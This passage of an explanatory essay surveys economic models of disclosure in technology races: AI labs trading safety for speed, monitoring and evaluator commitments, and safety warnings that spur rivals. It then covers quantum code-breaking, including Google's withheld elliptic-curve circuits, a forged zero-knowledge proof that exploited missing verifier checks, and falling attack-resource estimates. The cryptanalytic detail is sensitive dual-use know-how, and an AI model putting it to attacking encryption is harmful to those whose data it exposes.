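Economists have studied this choice mostly in patent races. *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) found that a firm gains by revealing a breakthrough only if its rival has not revealed one and research is costly. This makes sense if the aim is to make the rival quit, since a lagging firm has little reason to stop when research is cheap. According to Ding, a later version by Kocourek and Kováč (2026) works out when such news discourages a rival from continuing. Ding also describes a paper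 by Shao, Wu and Zhang (2026) in which a milestone encourages rivals by showing that the project is feasible, but discourages them by showing that the leader is further ahead. Firms disclose the milestone when the discouraging effect is stronger.

*Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) considers a two-stage race, such as inventing an engine and then building an aircraft around it. Neither of the two firms knows whether the first stage can be solved. A firm that solves it can publish the solution and collect a reward, but its rival can then use the solution and compete for the second stage on equal terms. If the firm keeps the solution secret, it can work on the second stage alone, but it has to share the first reward if its rival has also found the solution by the time either publishes.

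In the model's only symmetric equilibrium, firms publish early successes, hide later ones, and quit if they have found nothing by a certain date. Early on, the rival still has plenty of time to find the solution itself, so the firm does best to publish and secure the first reward. Later, the rival is close to giving up, and publishing would keep it in the race.

In one of Song and Zhao's examples, a solvable first stage takes a firm one year on average and the second takes two. Translated into weeks, a firm publishes a success in the first five weeks, hides one that comes between weeks 5 and 15, and quits after week 15. If research costs a quarter as much, firms publish until about week 70 and quit at about week 80. The period of secrecy lasts ten weeks in both cases, because its length does not depend on the cost of research:

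ln[*H*(*p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>) / (*Hp*<sub>1</sub> − *μp*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*H* + *μ*)

Here *H* and *μ* are the yearly rates of success in the two stages (1 and 0.5), and *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the rewards (1 and 0.2).

This pattern depends on the first reward being large. If *Hp*<sub>1</sub> were smaller than *μp*<sub>2</sub>, firms would have no reason to publish at all. It also depends on a solution not gaining value after it is found. Song and Zhao note that Bobtcheff and colleagues found the reverse order in a model where a solution gains value as its finder develops it. In that model, researchers hide a solution at first and publish it once it is mature.

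States seldom get anything like a patent for announcing a capability, although they sometimes gain prestige instead, as the Soviet Union did with Sputnik. A state that has broken a cipher would get no such reward for announcing it, so it has reasons only for secrecy.

### Whether rivals who know more take less care

In a patent race, the worst outcome for a firm is to lose. Some technologies could also cause a disaster that hurts everyone, and a developer may be able to go faster by taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines how the level of precaution developers choose depends on what they know about each other.

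Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is high, capability matters much more to winning than reducing safety does.

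For two teams, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity (*e*) | Importance of skill (*μ*) | Teams don't know even their own capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak. The stronger team wins, so the winner is dangerous only if both teams are weak, and the chance of that falls quickly as *μ* grows. When both capabilities are public, the leader takes risks if its rival is close behind. Two strong teams can easily be close, so this danger falls more slowly as *μ* grows. But public knowledge also lets a leader with a comfortable margin be careful, and this benefit outweighs the danger when enmity and *μ* are both low.

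Armstrong and colleagues conclude that more information generally increases the danger, but this is too broad to guide a decision about disclosure. In the safest column, teams don't know their own strength, and no team can create that condition by keeping secrets from others. The useful comparison is between the last two columns, either of which can be the more dangerous.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the higher score always wins. Two states have scores *k*<sub>1</sub> and *k*<sub>2</sub>, again capability minus safety, and the chance that state 1 wins is

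*e*<sup>*mk*<sub>1</sub></sup> / (*e*<sup>*mk*<sub>1</sub></sup> + *e*<sup>*mk*<sub>2</sub></sup>)

In this formula, *e* is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not enmity, and *m* is the race's *decisiveness*, or how reliably a small lead wins. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if *m* is 1 and 88% if *m* is 10.

When luck matters a great deal, cutting corners gains a state little, so both states are careful. Public knowledge is then safer than private knowledge, because it reassures weak states that would otherwise have gambled. In a decisive race between bitter rivals, public knowledge can be more dangerous, because two states that see they are close will both sacrifice safety for a small advantage. In the main simulation, which kind of knowledge is safer changes when *m* is about 6. But the change may matter little at those settings, because as *m* grows without limit, the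 model becomes the earlier one, whose formulas give a 49% risk of disaster with either kind of knowledge.

Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness is safer early in a field's development and secrecy safer near the end. They point to the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for one ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing. By 1942 the task was much clearer, and the Americans pressed ahead to the first test even though some of their physicists worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. But the United States had also entered the war by 1942, which would have made it hurry anyway.

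The paper's other historical cases are at most suggestive. Sputnik's public success spurred the United States, which was close behind and launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa built nuclear weapons secretly and set off no race, but it had no close competitor. In the 1950s missile race, the United States sped up because it wrongly believed it was behind. These cases show how fast states moved but not how much safety they gave up.

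A large gap may not make a hostile rival more cautious either. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier version of the paper found that a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

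The effect of disclosure on a race also depends on what a developer discloses. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom judged openness about safety methods and goals probably beneficial, but argued that openness about source code, scientific results and possibly capabilities could bring competitors closer together just before advanced AI arrives. The leader might then lose the race if it used any safety measure that caused a delay. This is an argument for selective disclosure, although publishing a safety method can also reveal how advanced its inventor's work is.

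### When rivals can respond to what they see

Information looks harmful in these models partly because the competitors choose their safety levels once and can't react to each other. If they can react, each may agree to hold back as long as the other does, and then secrecy becomes a problem.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's rival sees its progress only when it deploys its technology, after a lag of *L* years. If a firm at full speed gains one unit of capability a year and safety gains *g*, a firm that races secretly builds a lead of *L* × (1 − *g*) before its rival can respond.

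How much lag the firms can tolerate depends on the risk of disaster. Suppose *g* is 0.5, each unit of progress raises a firm's own profits at a rate of 20% and lowers its rival's at 12%, and firms discount future profits at 10% a year. If being ahead of safety carries a 4% yearly risk of disaster, any lag makes mutual restraint impossible. If the risk is 5%, the firms can sustain restraint with a lag of up to 2.8 years, and at 6% with up to 5.9 years. At 10% they can sustain it with any lag, because racing is unattractive even to a firm that nobody is watching. Restraint is never guaranteed, though, because both firms racing is also an equilibrium whatever the lag.

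Fudenberg and Koh argue that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example to an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests AI models. The firm promises in advance to reveal whatever the evaluator finds, unlike a firm that simply boasts about a breakthrough.

But more transparency doesn't always help. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm that stops can't start again, and each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops. If trust is low, both race until disaster arrives. If it is moderate, they may both stop at once or both race forever. Faster detection then tempts each firm to let the other stop first, since it will soon find out whether the other has. A modest improvement in monitoring can therefore destroy an agreement to stop, and only a much larger improvement would restore it.

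A leader can also trade information for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a bargain in which a laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of leadership are high, the bargain works only for some sizes of the gap between the two.

### Why a safety warning can speed up a rival

In most of these models, circumstances determine what each side can see. Ding includes *The simple game theory of AI race* (2026), by Biais, Landier and Vives, in this group. His own model lets a laboratory choose whether to disclose information, which concerns a danger rather than a success.

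Laboratory A has tested its AI and may have found proof of a dangerous capability. A also knows whether its research is advanced. If A publishes a warning, outside defenders repair the weakness, which makes an accident less likely. Its competitor, laboratory B, also sees the warning and decides whether to speed up its own research. Because advanced laboratories find dangerous capabilities more often, B learns something about A's progress from the warning, even if only indirectly.

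B gains more from speeding up if A is advanced, because B then has a valuable lead to close. This assumes that B can still catch up. If A's lead were unbeatable, news of its progress would discourage B, as in the patent races.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *q* | Share of dangerous findings that come from advanced laboratories | 0.6 |
| *u* | How likely B must think it is that A is advanced before speeding up pays | 0.4 |
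| *K*<sub>H</sub> | A's loss if B speeds up and A is advanced | 3 |
| *K*<sub>L</sub> | A's loss if B speeds up and A is less advanced | 1 |
| *C* | Highest possible cost of preparing a report; all costs from 0 to *C* are equally likely | 10 |
| *b* | A's total return from reporting, including lower accident risk and any reward | 2.3 or 3.45 |
| *x* | Chance that B speeds up after a warning | To be calculated |

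B's payoffs determine the threshold *u*. For example, catching up might be worth 10 to B against an advanced laboratory and nothing against a less advanced one. If speeding up lowers B's payoff by 2 and the confirmed danger lowers it by an expected 2 more, then *u* is (2 + 2)/10 = 0.4.

A laboratory reports if its cost of doing so is below *b* − *Kx*, where *K* is its own loss from pursuit. An advanced laboratory has the larger loss, so it stays silent more often, even with exactly the same evidence of danger. Since *q* is greater than *u* here, B's chance of speeding up is

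*x* = *b* / *b*<sup>†</sup>, up to a maximum of 1

where

*b*<sup>†</sup> = *K*<sub>H</sub> + (1 − *q*) × *u* × (*K*<sub>H</sub> − *K*<sub>L</sub>) / (*q* − *u*)

= 3 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 2 / 0.2 = 4.6

| | *b* = 2.3 | *b* = 3.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that B speeds up after a warning | 50% | 75% |
| Advanced laboratories that report a dangerous finding | 8% | 12% |
| Less advanced laboratories that report one | 18% | 27% |
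| B's belief, after a warning, that A is advanced | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Dangerous findings that lead B to speed up | 6% | 13.5% |

The case where *b* is 2.3 shows why B speeds up only some of the time. If B never sped up, both kinds of laboratory would report 23% of their findings, and B would think a reporting laboratory had a 0.6 chance of being advanced. B would then want to speed up, because that chance is above 0.4. If B always sped up, no advanced laboratory would report, so B would have no reason to speed up. The two sides settle where B puts the chance at exactly 0.4 and has no preference between speeding up and not.

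The belief therefore stays at 0.4 when the return rises. A larger return leads more of the advanced laboratories to report, but B then speeds up more often, which leads just enough of them to stay silent again. A regulator that checked only the number and technical content of warnings would see more warnings of the same kind as before, even though raising the return by half has more than doubled the share of dangerous findings that speed up the race.

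Whether this makes an accident more likely depends on how much the defenders' repairs lower the risk. In Ding's illustration, repairs lower it by 3 percentage points and pursuit raises it by 4. At a 50% chance of pursuit, a warning lowers the risk by 1 point on average. At 75% the two effects cancel, so any return above 3.45 would make warnings harmful overall. A laboratory that reports only to lower its own accident risk will not go past that point, because doing so would make it less safe, but publicity or a government reward can push it further.

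A confidential channel that informs defenders but not B can reduce the problem. Suppose a confidential report is worth 2.0 to A and a public one 2.3. In equilibrium, the chance of pursuit after a public warning falls from 50% to the difference between these values divided by *K*<sub>H</sub>, or 0.3/3 = 10%. Advanced laboratories now report 20% of their dangerous findings instead of 8%, and about half of those reports are confidential. Less advanced laboratories report 22%, all publicly. But Ding assumes that the confidential channel never leaks, and a channel that reached enough defenders to be useful might well leak.

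The model also leaves out much of what real warnings reveal. Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of its Mythos model, which motivated the paper, included benchmark results, so competitors did not have to infer the company's progress from the reported danger alone.

### What would test these models

Armstrong and colleagues, Emery-Xu and colleagues, Fudenberg and Koh and Ding don't test their models of dangerous races on data from real races. The nearest thing to such a test is a laboratory game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026). Participants played in pairs and repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately but increased a player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%,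 60% or 90%.

Before collecting data, the experimenters predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that attitudes to risk would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. In a later analysis of 338 participants, people chose unsafe development more often when their opponent had just done so. They also chose it more often when they were behind, but this result was weaker and was no longer statistically significant when players' first moves were excluded.

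This fits the idea that visible competition makes people less careful, but the experiment did not vary what the players could see. The setbacks also hurt only the player who took the risks, whereas the models concern disasters that everyone shares. A better test would show players in some pairs only their own position and players in other pairs both positions, while varying how reliably a small lead wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues would expect public positions to make play safer when luck matters a lot.

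Data from real laboratories would be harder to get. Ding proposes comparing public warnings with an oversight body's confidential records of every dangerous finding, to show which laboratories stayed silent. Researchers could also compare what happens after compulsory and voluntary reports, provided the rules had not changed because of technical progress. Both methods require knowing what the competitor had already planned, because a training run that starts a week after a warning is evidence of pursuit only if the competitor had originally planned to start it later.

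## Quantum code-breaking

Several governments and companies are trying to build quantum computers. One that is large and reliable enough could break the public-key encryption that much of the internet relies on. Specialists call such a machine a *cryptographically relevant quantum computer*. Nobody has announced one, and whoever builds the first will have to decide whether to reveal it or keep it secret.

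### What Shor's algorithm does

Public-key encryption relies on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. In RSA, one of the two main kinds, a user's public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers. A computer can multiply the primes instantly, but no known method lets an ordinary computer recover them from a 617-digit product in a useful amount of time. Anyone who recovered them could work out the private key.

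In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a way for a quantum computer to factor a number by looking for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, one divides the powers of 2 (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and so on) by 15 and keeps the remainders, which are 2, 4, 8, 1, repeating every four steps. Raising 2 to half that number of steps gives 2² = 4, and the numbers just below and above 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. With a larger number, the two neighbours often share a factor with it, which an ordinary computer can extract quickly. If they don't, one tries again with the powers of a different number.

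The hard part is finding the length of the pattern, because an RSA key's pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to reach the first repeat. A quantum computer can do the calculation for a huge number of powers at once, but it can't list the answers, because a measurement gives only one result. Shor's algorithm makes the possible results interfere like waves. Results unrelated to the pattern's length mostly cancel out, so the measured result probably reveals that length. Aaronson tells a reader of his blog that few problems of practical interest have this kind of structure, and that the world was unlucky to base its internet security on some that do.

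The other main kind of public-key encryption uses elliptic curves. The public key is a point on a curve, which the user reaches by adding a fixed starting point to itself a secret number of times. That number is the private key, and Shor's algorithm can find it too. Quantum computers will probably break elliptic-curve encryption before they break RSA. Aaronson explains in *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits* that elliptic curves resist ordinary attacks so well that people use 256-bit keys with them, instead of the 2,048-bit keys used with RSA, and that the computing resources Shor's algorithm needs depend mostly on key length.

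### Why the owner of a working machine might hide it

An attacker with a code-breaking quantum computer could read messages and forge signatures. Elliptic-curve cryptography helps protect web traffic, software updates and electronic passports, according to *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google's quantum computing team and outside collaborators.

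The countermeasure, *post-quantum cryptography*, already exists. It runs on ordinary computers and uses mathematical problems that no known quantum algorithm solves efficiently. The US standards agency, NIST, has published standards for it, but many organisations have been slow to adopt them. News of a working code-breaking machine would push them to switch faster, and the machine's owner would lose access to each target's new messages once that target switched. If the owner kept the machine secret, it could go on reading the messages of everyone who had not yet switched.

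How long the machine stayed hidden would depend partly on what its owner wanted. Decrypting a recorded message leaves nothing for the target to notice, but stealing bitcoins would leave transfers in Bitcoin's public records. Babbush and colleagues estimate that an old type of Bitcoin address holds more than 1.7 million bitcoins whose owners' public keys anyone can see. A thief with a quantum computer could take these coins. An intelligence agency would probably leave them alone to protect its access to messages, while a criminal group would have little reason to hold back. A company that sells computing time would more likely announce its machine, because it needs customers and investors.

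### Messages recorded now and read later

An attacker can start collecting before it has a machine, by recording encrypted messages and storing them until it can read them. CircleID's *The Pending Encryption Crisis* reports experts' warnings that hackers are already doing this. The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple rule for deciding whether an organisation should worry. Let *x* be the number of years its messages must stay secret, *y* the years it needs to replace its encryption, and *z* the years until a machine exists. It has a problem if

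*x* + *y* > *z*

Suppose a company's messages must stay secret for 10 years, replacing its encryption takes 5 years, and a machine will exist in 8. A message that the company sends at the end of the fifth year, just before it finishes the replacement, must stay secret until year 15. The machine can read it from year 8, which leaves it exposed for

10 + 5 − 8 = 7 years

A message sent today must stay secret until year 10, so it is exposed for two years. Switching encryption overnight would not protect that message if somebody had already recorded it.

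Signatures are less urgent, because an attacker can't forge one until the machine works. In the example, the company could replace its signatures three years before the machine works. But keys built into equipment that nobody can update will remain a problem as long as the equipment is in use.

### What happens to those who wait for news

In Mosca's rule, *z* is the date when a machine first works, which may be years before the public hears of it. Suppose the machine in the example works in year 8, but its owner keeps it secret until a leak in year 11.

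| When the company starts replacing its encryption | When it finishes | How long the owner can read new messages as they are sent |
|---|---|---|
| Today | Year 5 | Never |
| Year 8, if the owner announces the machine at once | Year 13 | 5 years |
| Year 11, after the leak | Year 16 | 8 years |

Only three of the eight years in the last row result from the owner's secrecy. The company loses the other five because it waited, and it would have lost them even if the owner had announced the machine on its first day.

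Progress from factoring 21 to 35 to larger numbers may not give the earlier warning that some people expect. Quantum computers make errors, and until error correction works well, they won't factor impressively large numbers. After that, the numbers could grow very quickly. In *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, Aaronson compares expecting a series of smaller successes to asking the Manhattan Project in 1943 when it would produce at least a small nuclear explosion. He suggests watching the accuracy of basic operations and how many extra components error correction needs.

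Outsiders may not always be able to see even these. In his earlier post, Aaronson warned that researchers who estimate what it would take to break real encryption will at some point stop publishing their estimates, and that this point, for all anyone knows, "may have been passed already".

### How new encryption reduces the secret's value

A hidden quantum computer is worth less as more people adopt post-quantum cryptography. Suppose, for example, that a year's messages are worth 10 to an eavesdropper when they are new and lose 1 a year until they are worth nothing. The eavesdropper has recorded everything and gets a quantum computer in year 8.

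If nobody has changed their encryption, the recordings are worth 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55, and each new year of messages adds another 10. If everyone switched in year 5, the newest readable messages are three years old, so the recordings are worth 7 + 6 + … + 1 = 28, and no new messages add to that value. If the machine arrives in year 11 instead, the recordings are worth 10, and by year 15 they are worth nothing.

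Switching to quantum-resistant encryption affects whether the owner of a code-breaking machine reveals it, as well as how much the owner gains from it. An owner that can read only old recordings loses little by announcing the machine, because nobody can change the encryption on a message already in someone else's archive. It might still stay silent to hide whose messages it had collected.

Besides old recordings, new encryption can't protect bitcoins that stay at vulnerable addresses, and only their owners can move them to safer ones. Babbush and colleagues estimate that up to 2.3 million bitcoins are both vulnerable and dormant, often because their owners have lost the private keys. Post-quantum methods may also have weaknesses of their own. In November 2026 Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack that slightly weakens the mathematics behind two of the new standards, though Otto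 (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that it poses no practical risk.

Deadlines for moving away from vulnerable cryptography range from 2027 to 2035. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports that a NIST draft would discourage public-key methods of a common strength after 2030 and forbid them after 2035, and that US guidance calls for new signatures in sensitive federal systems by 2031. Google has set itself a 2029 deadline. The NSA's deadline is the earliest and applies to new purchases for national security systems from January 1, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *NSA Warns Future Quantum Computers Could Break Widely Used Public-Key Cryptography*.

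### Google's hidden circuits

In 2025 Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, found a way to cut the resources needed for quantum attacks on elliptic curves by a factor of about ten. He had published similar improvements before and planned to publish this one. Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, recalls that this time he met resistance. He put the chance that a code-breaking machine would exist within years at between 10% and 50%. If it did, some companies, especially hardware makers, might not replace their encryption in time, and the details of his method could help attackers more than defenders.

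On March 31, 2026, Google compromised by announcing how large a machine the attack would need but withholding the *circuits*, the exact sequences of operations the machine would carry out. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) gives figures for two versions of the attack. One needs fewer than 1,200 *logical qubits* and 90 million *Toffoli gates*, and the other fewer than 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit, and a logical qubit is a reliable one made by combining hundreds of unreliable physical qubits. Toffoli gates are the operations that largely determine how long the attack takes. Google estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of the number in earlier estimates, could finish in minutes.

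A quantum computer could do half the work in advance and then find a Bitcoin private key about nine minutes after receiving the public key. Bitcoin takes ten minutes on average to record a transaction, so a thief could sometimes redirect a payment before it was recorded.

Google wanted people to believe these figures without seeing the circuits. Babbush and colleagues worried that users who overestimated the resources an attack would need would put off replacing their encryption, and that unsupported claims could damage confidence in cryptocurrencies. They therefore published a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that they have circuits with the stated properties and reveals nothing else about them.

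The proof covers only one step of the attack, the addition of two points on the curve, which the attack repeats 28 times. Google wrote a public program that takes a secret circuit, tests it on 9,024 random inputs and counts its qubits and gates. The proof shows that Google ran this program on some circuit and that the circuit passed. The program derives the test inputs from the circuit itself, so Google could not simply choose inputs that its circuit handled well. Anyone can use a known method to calculate how many qubits and gates the whole attack needs from the numbers for one addition.

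### A forged proof

Two weeks later the security company Trail of Bits published a proof that seemed to beat Google's. Google's checking software accepted it, even though it was for a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, which is impossible for this task.

Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains how the company exploited two missing checks in Google's program. The program did not check that every instruction in the circuit was valid, so Trail of Bits used invalid codes to make it carry out Toffoli gates without counting them. It also did not check that a gate's inputs and output were different qubits. This let the forged circuit erase information in a way that no quantum circuit can, which made it much easier to design. The circuit actually used about six million Toffoli gates.

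Google corrected the program, and its estimates did not change. But the forgery shows that the original proof was not a credible signal, because someone without a better circuit could have produced it. Readers who believed the figures in the first two weeks were relying on the researchers' reputations. Trail of Bits similarly concludes that such proofs move trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and the people who build proof systems. Trail of Bits also says it could not have found the flaws if Google had not published its program with good documentation.

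### How others found the circuits

At the start of June, Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, published circuits that nearly matched Google's on qubits and used fewer gates. Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, released the code as well. The paper gives a formula for the cost of the whole attack:

gates for the whole attack = 28 × (gates for one addition + 196,608)

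The extra 196,608 gates look up the points to add.

| Circuit | Qubits for one addition | Gates for one addition | Gates for the whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million | 81 million (Google said under 90 million) |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | 64 million (Google said under 70 million) |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million | 72 million |
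| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million | 58 million |

Gidney congratulated Schrottenloher and explained why the secret was so easy to find. The most computationally demanding part of adding two points is a multiplication, and Google had already published a more efficient way to multiply in a paper about a different quantum algorithm. Gidney wrote that "we knew that all anyone had to do" was read those earlier papers, and he had not expected the secret to last the year.

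Gidney gave three reasons why such proofs will probably fail again. Announcing a secret solution draws attention to the problem, and in a field as small as quantum computing this could multiply the number of people working on it by a hundred. Knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. Violent people can also learn from the proof whom to threaten for the method. He concluded, "We should just publish openly."

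The contest that his paper inspired supports his first reason. More than a hundred participants, many working with AI agents, competed to design the circuit for adding points with the lowest score, calculated by multiplying its qubits by its gates. By July 26 the best score was less than half of Google's. Long and colleagues caution that the contest's task was slightly easier than the one in a real attack. A version they adapted for the real attack needs 1,162 qubits and 1.68 million gates for one addition, which still scores about a third below Google's. For the whole attack, *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) cites an estimate by Initio Intelligence of 24.9 to 28.2 million gates on 1,380 to 2,022 logical qubits. That is less than half as many gates as either of Google's circuits.

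In *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, Ivezic (2026) argues that hiding a design while publishing how well it performs is a contradiction. The episode doesn't quite show this, because the main idea was already in print. A method built on an unpublished idea might stay secret longer, as GCHQ's and IBM's did. The two months of secrecy protected no one, since no existing machine could have run the circuits. But the announcement attracted the people who improved on them, and Google won't be able to undo that if machines that can run the circuits are built sooner than most researchers expect.

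### Oratomic published its method

In the same week as Google's announcement, researchers including a team at Oratomic, a company in Pasadena, published a different way to reduce the resources the attack needs. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) describes a machine that uses individual atoms as qubits. Because the machine can move the atoms, it can use error-correction methods that need fewer physical qubits for each logical one. The researchers estimate that with about 26,000 atoms, it could break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key in a few days. Breaking RSA would take 10 to 100 times as long.

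The Oratomic paper explained its methods openly. The machine it describes uses atoms, which are slower than Google's superconducting qubits, so it could not steal a Bitcoin payment in transit. It could still read recorded messages or take coins from an address with a visible public key. An attacker needs both efficient circuits and efficient error correction. Google kept its circuits secret, but the Oratomic paper published its error-correction methods, so Google's secrecy gave only partial protection. Google urged other research teams to adopt its approach, but a norm of secrecy does little unless nearly everyone follows it.

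### What physicists and cryptographers disagree about

When Aaronson heard about Google's plan, he thought of Frisch and Peierls keeping their uranium estimate out of the journals in 1940. He wondered whether quantum computing researchers would soon need to withhold results too. The cryptographers he most respects strongly disagreed. They told him that their field had decades of experience with this question and that the answer was to publish, even if this frightened people who still used vulnerable encryption, because perhaps those people needed to be frightened.

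One of them, Nadia Heninger, had made the same case to Aaronson earlier, about a paper that lowered the estimated resources needed to break RSA. Cryptographers usually warn the affected parties first and wait, often for 90 days, before publishing. Aaronson came away thinking that researchers who find attacks requiring fewer resources should probably disclose them.

The cryptographers are right that users can replace their encryption if they learn in time that it is weak, whereas a city could not protect itself from an atomic bomb by reading Frisch and Peierls. But the usual waiting period of ninety days before disclosure, though long enough to correct a program, is far too short to replace the encryption in banks, passports and satellites. Babbush and colleagues point out that researchers often wait longer when a flaw is hard to fix. Waiting until everyone was safe, however, might take a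 decade, and someone else would almost certainly find the method before then.

### The case for official secrecy

One argument for keeping the best quantum circuits secret is that it could, for a while, stop criminals who lack the skill to design them. Companies already rent out time on quantum computers over the internet. Aaronson points out that a customer might claim to be simulating a material but secretly run Shor's algorithm, and the company might be unable to tell. The first machines capable of breaking codes will barely be large enough to do so, so an attacker would need a very efficient circuit.

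Hiding the attack circuit would not stop a government. In *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?* (Simon 2026), a discussion on a cryptography mailing list, Jeffrey Burdges argued that a state-backed attacker "can always hire people who'll eventually reproduce a result like this". Hiding a circuit therefore helps most against weak attackers, and only after someone has built a quantum computer that those attackers can rent.

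A government that builds a quantum computer able to break current encryption has reason to hide it, since it could read the messages of rivals who had not yet switched to encryption the machine can't break. But it also needs its own banks, companies and agencies to make the same switch. It can urge them to do so without admitting that the machine exists, although rivals can read the same advice and use the same standards. If it said nothing about the danger, it could read rivals' messages for longer, but its own citizens would be exposed to anyone else who built such a machine.

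Governments can also try to slow a rival's hardware development. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department began controlling exports of advanced quantum computers. Its rule covers machines with as few as 34 qubits if they are very accurate, and larger machines even if they are less accurate. The rapid spread of circuits suggests that hardware is the main obstacle, and if so, it is a sensible thing to control. But the controls also give a rival a reason to make its own components. It would then buy less abroad, leaving less evidence of what it was building.

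### How close the machines are

Aaronson wrote in April 2026 that several companies had programmable machines with hundreds of qubits, whose two-qubit operations worked about 99.9% of the time. These machines could run circuits with thousands of operations. In the discussion that Simon started, Ivezic put the best demonstrated calculation on logical qubits at roughly 10,000 operations. He put breaking RSA at 6.5 billion, about 650,000 times as many.

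However, estimates of the number of qubits needed for an attack keep falling. Schrottenloher notes that the estimate for RSA fell from 20 million physical qubits in 2021 to one million in a more recent paper by Gidney. In October 2026, the French company Alice & Bob estimated that 22,593 qubits of a special type could break RSA in three days (Ivezic 2026, *Alice & Bob*).

| Estimate | Target | Type of qubit | Physical qubits | Time |
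|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Superconducting | Under 500,000 | Minutes |
| Oratomic, March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Atoms | About 26,000 | A few days |
| Alice & Bob, October 2026 | 2,048-bit RSA | "Cat" qubits | 22,593 | Three days |

The last two figures look much better than Google's, but they depend on different hardware. A small machine that nobody knows how to build may take longer to arrive than a large one of a familiar type. Estimates can also leave out practical problems. Ivezic (2026), in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates*, points out that Gidney's figure of a million qubits assumes that none are defective.

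Long and colleagues cite a forecast that, under stated assumptions about hardware, a quantum computer will break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key between 2027 and 2033. That range is too wide to set a precise date for replacing encryption, but the early end is close enough that an organisation that must protect secrets for ten years and needs five years to replace its encryption should already have started.

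### What is known of China's program

China is spending heavily on quantum computing. According to *China Mobilizes New Capital and Regulations to Supercharge Quantum Computing Infrastructure* (2026), its quantum companies raised more than 14.68 billion yuan (about $2 billion) in the year to late June, and officials are building domestic supply chains to reduce the effect of Western export controls. Origin Quantum raised 3 billion yuan of this. Two Chinese research centres said in a statement that the company's Origin Wukong machines have completed more than a million tasks for users around the world (Zhang, 2026, *China's homegrown Origin Wukong' superconducting quantum computer develops dual capabilities*).

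Nothing in these reports suggests a machine that can break encryption. At a conference in September 2026, Lu Zhaoyang, a senior figure at the University of Science and Technology of China's Shanghai institute, called quantum computing very hyped and "quite 'raw'", according to *Top Chinese Physicist Cautions Against Quantum Computing Hype for AI Models* (2026). Lu also said code-breaking is one of the few areas where quantum computers offer a real speedup. Lu may well be sincere, but if China had a secret program that was further ahead, it would have good reason to let its scientists say the same things. Commercial machines and fundraising reveal little about such a program, because a code-breaking agency doesn't need customers or investors.

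China's defensive work is easier to interpret. In August 2026 a Shanghai university and a state consortium led by China Telecom launched PQMagic, a project to develop Chinese post-quantum encryption for power grids, banks and telecommunications (*China Counterattacks Western Quantum Threats With New Open-Source Cryptography Engine*, 2026). The project doesn't show whether China expects to build a code-breaking machine or only fears that others will. If PQMagic succeeds, an American code-breaking machine could decrypt fewer new Chinese messages, even if the machine stayed secret.

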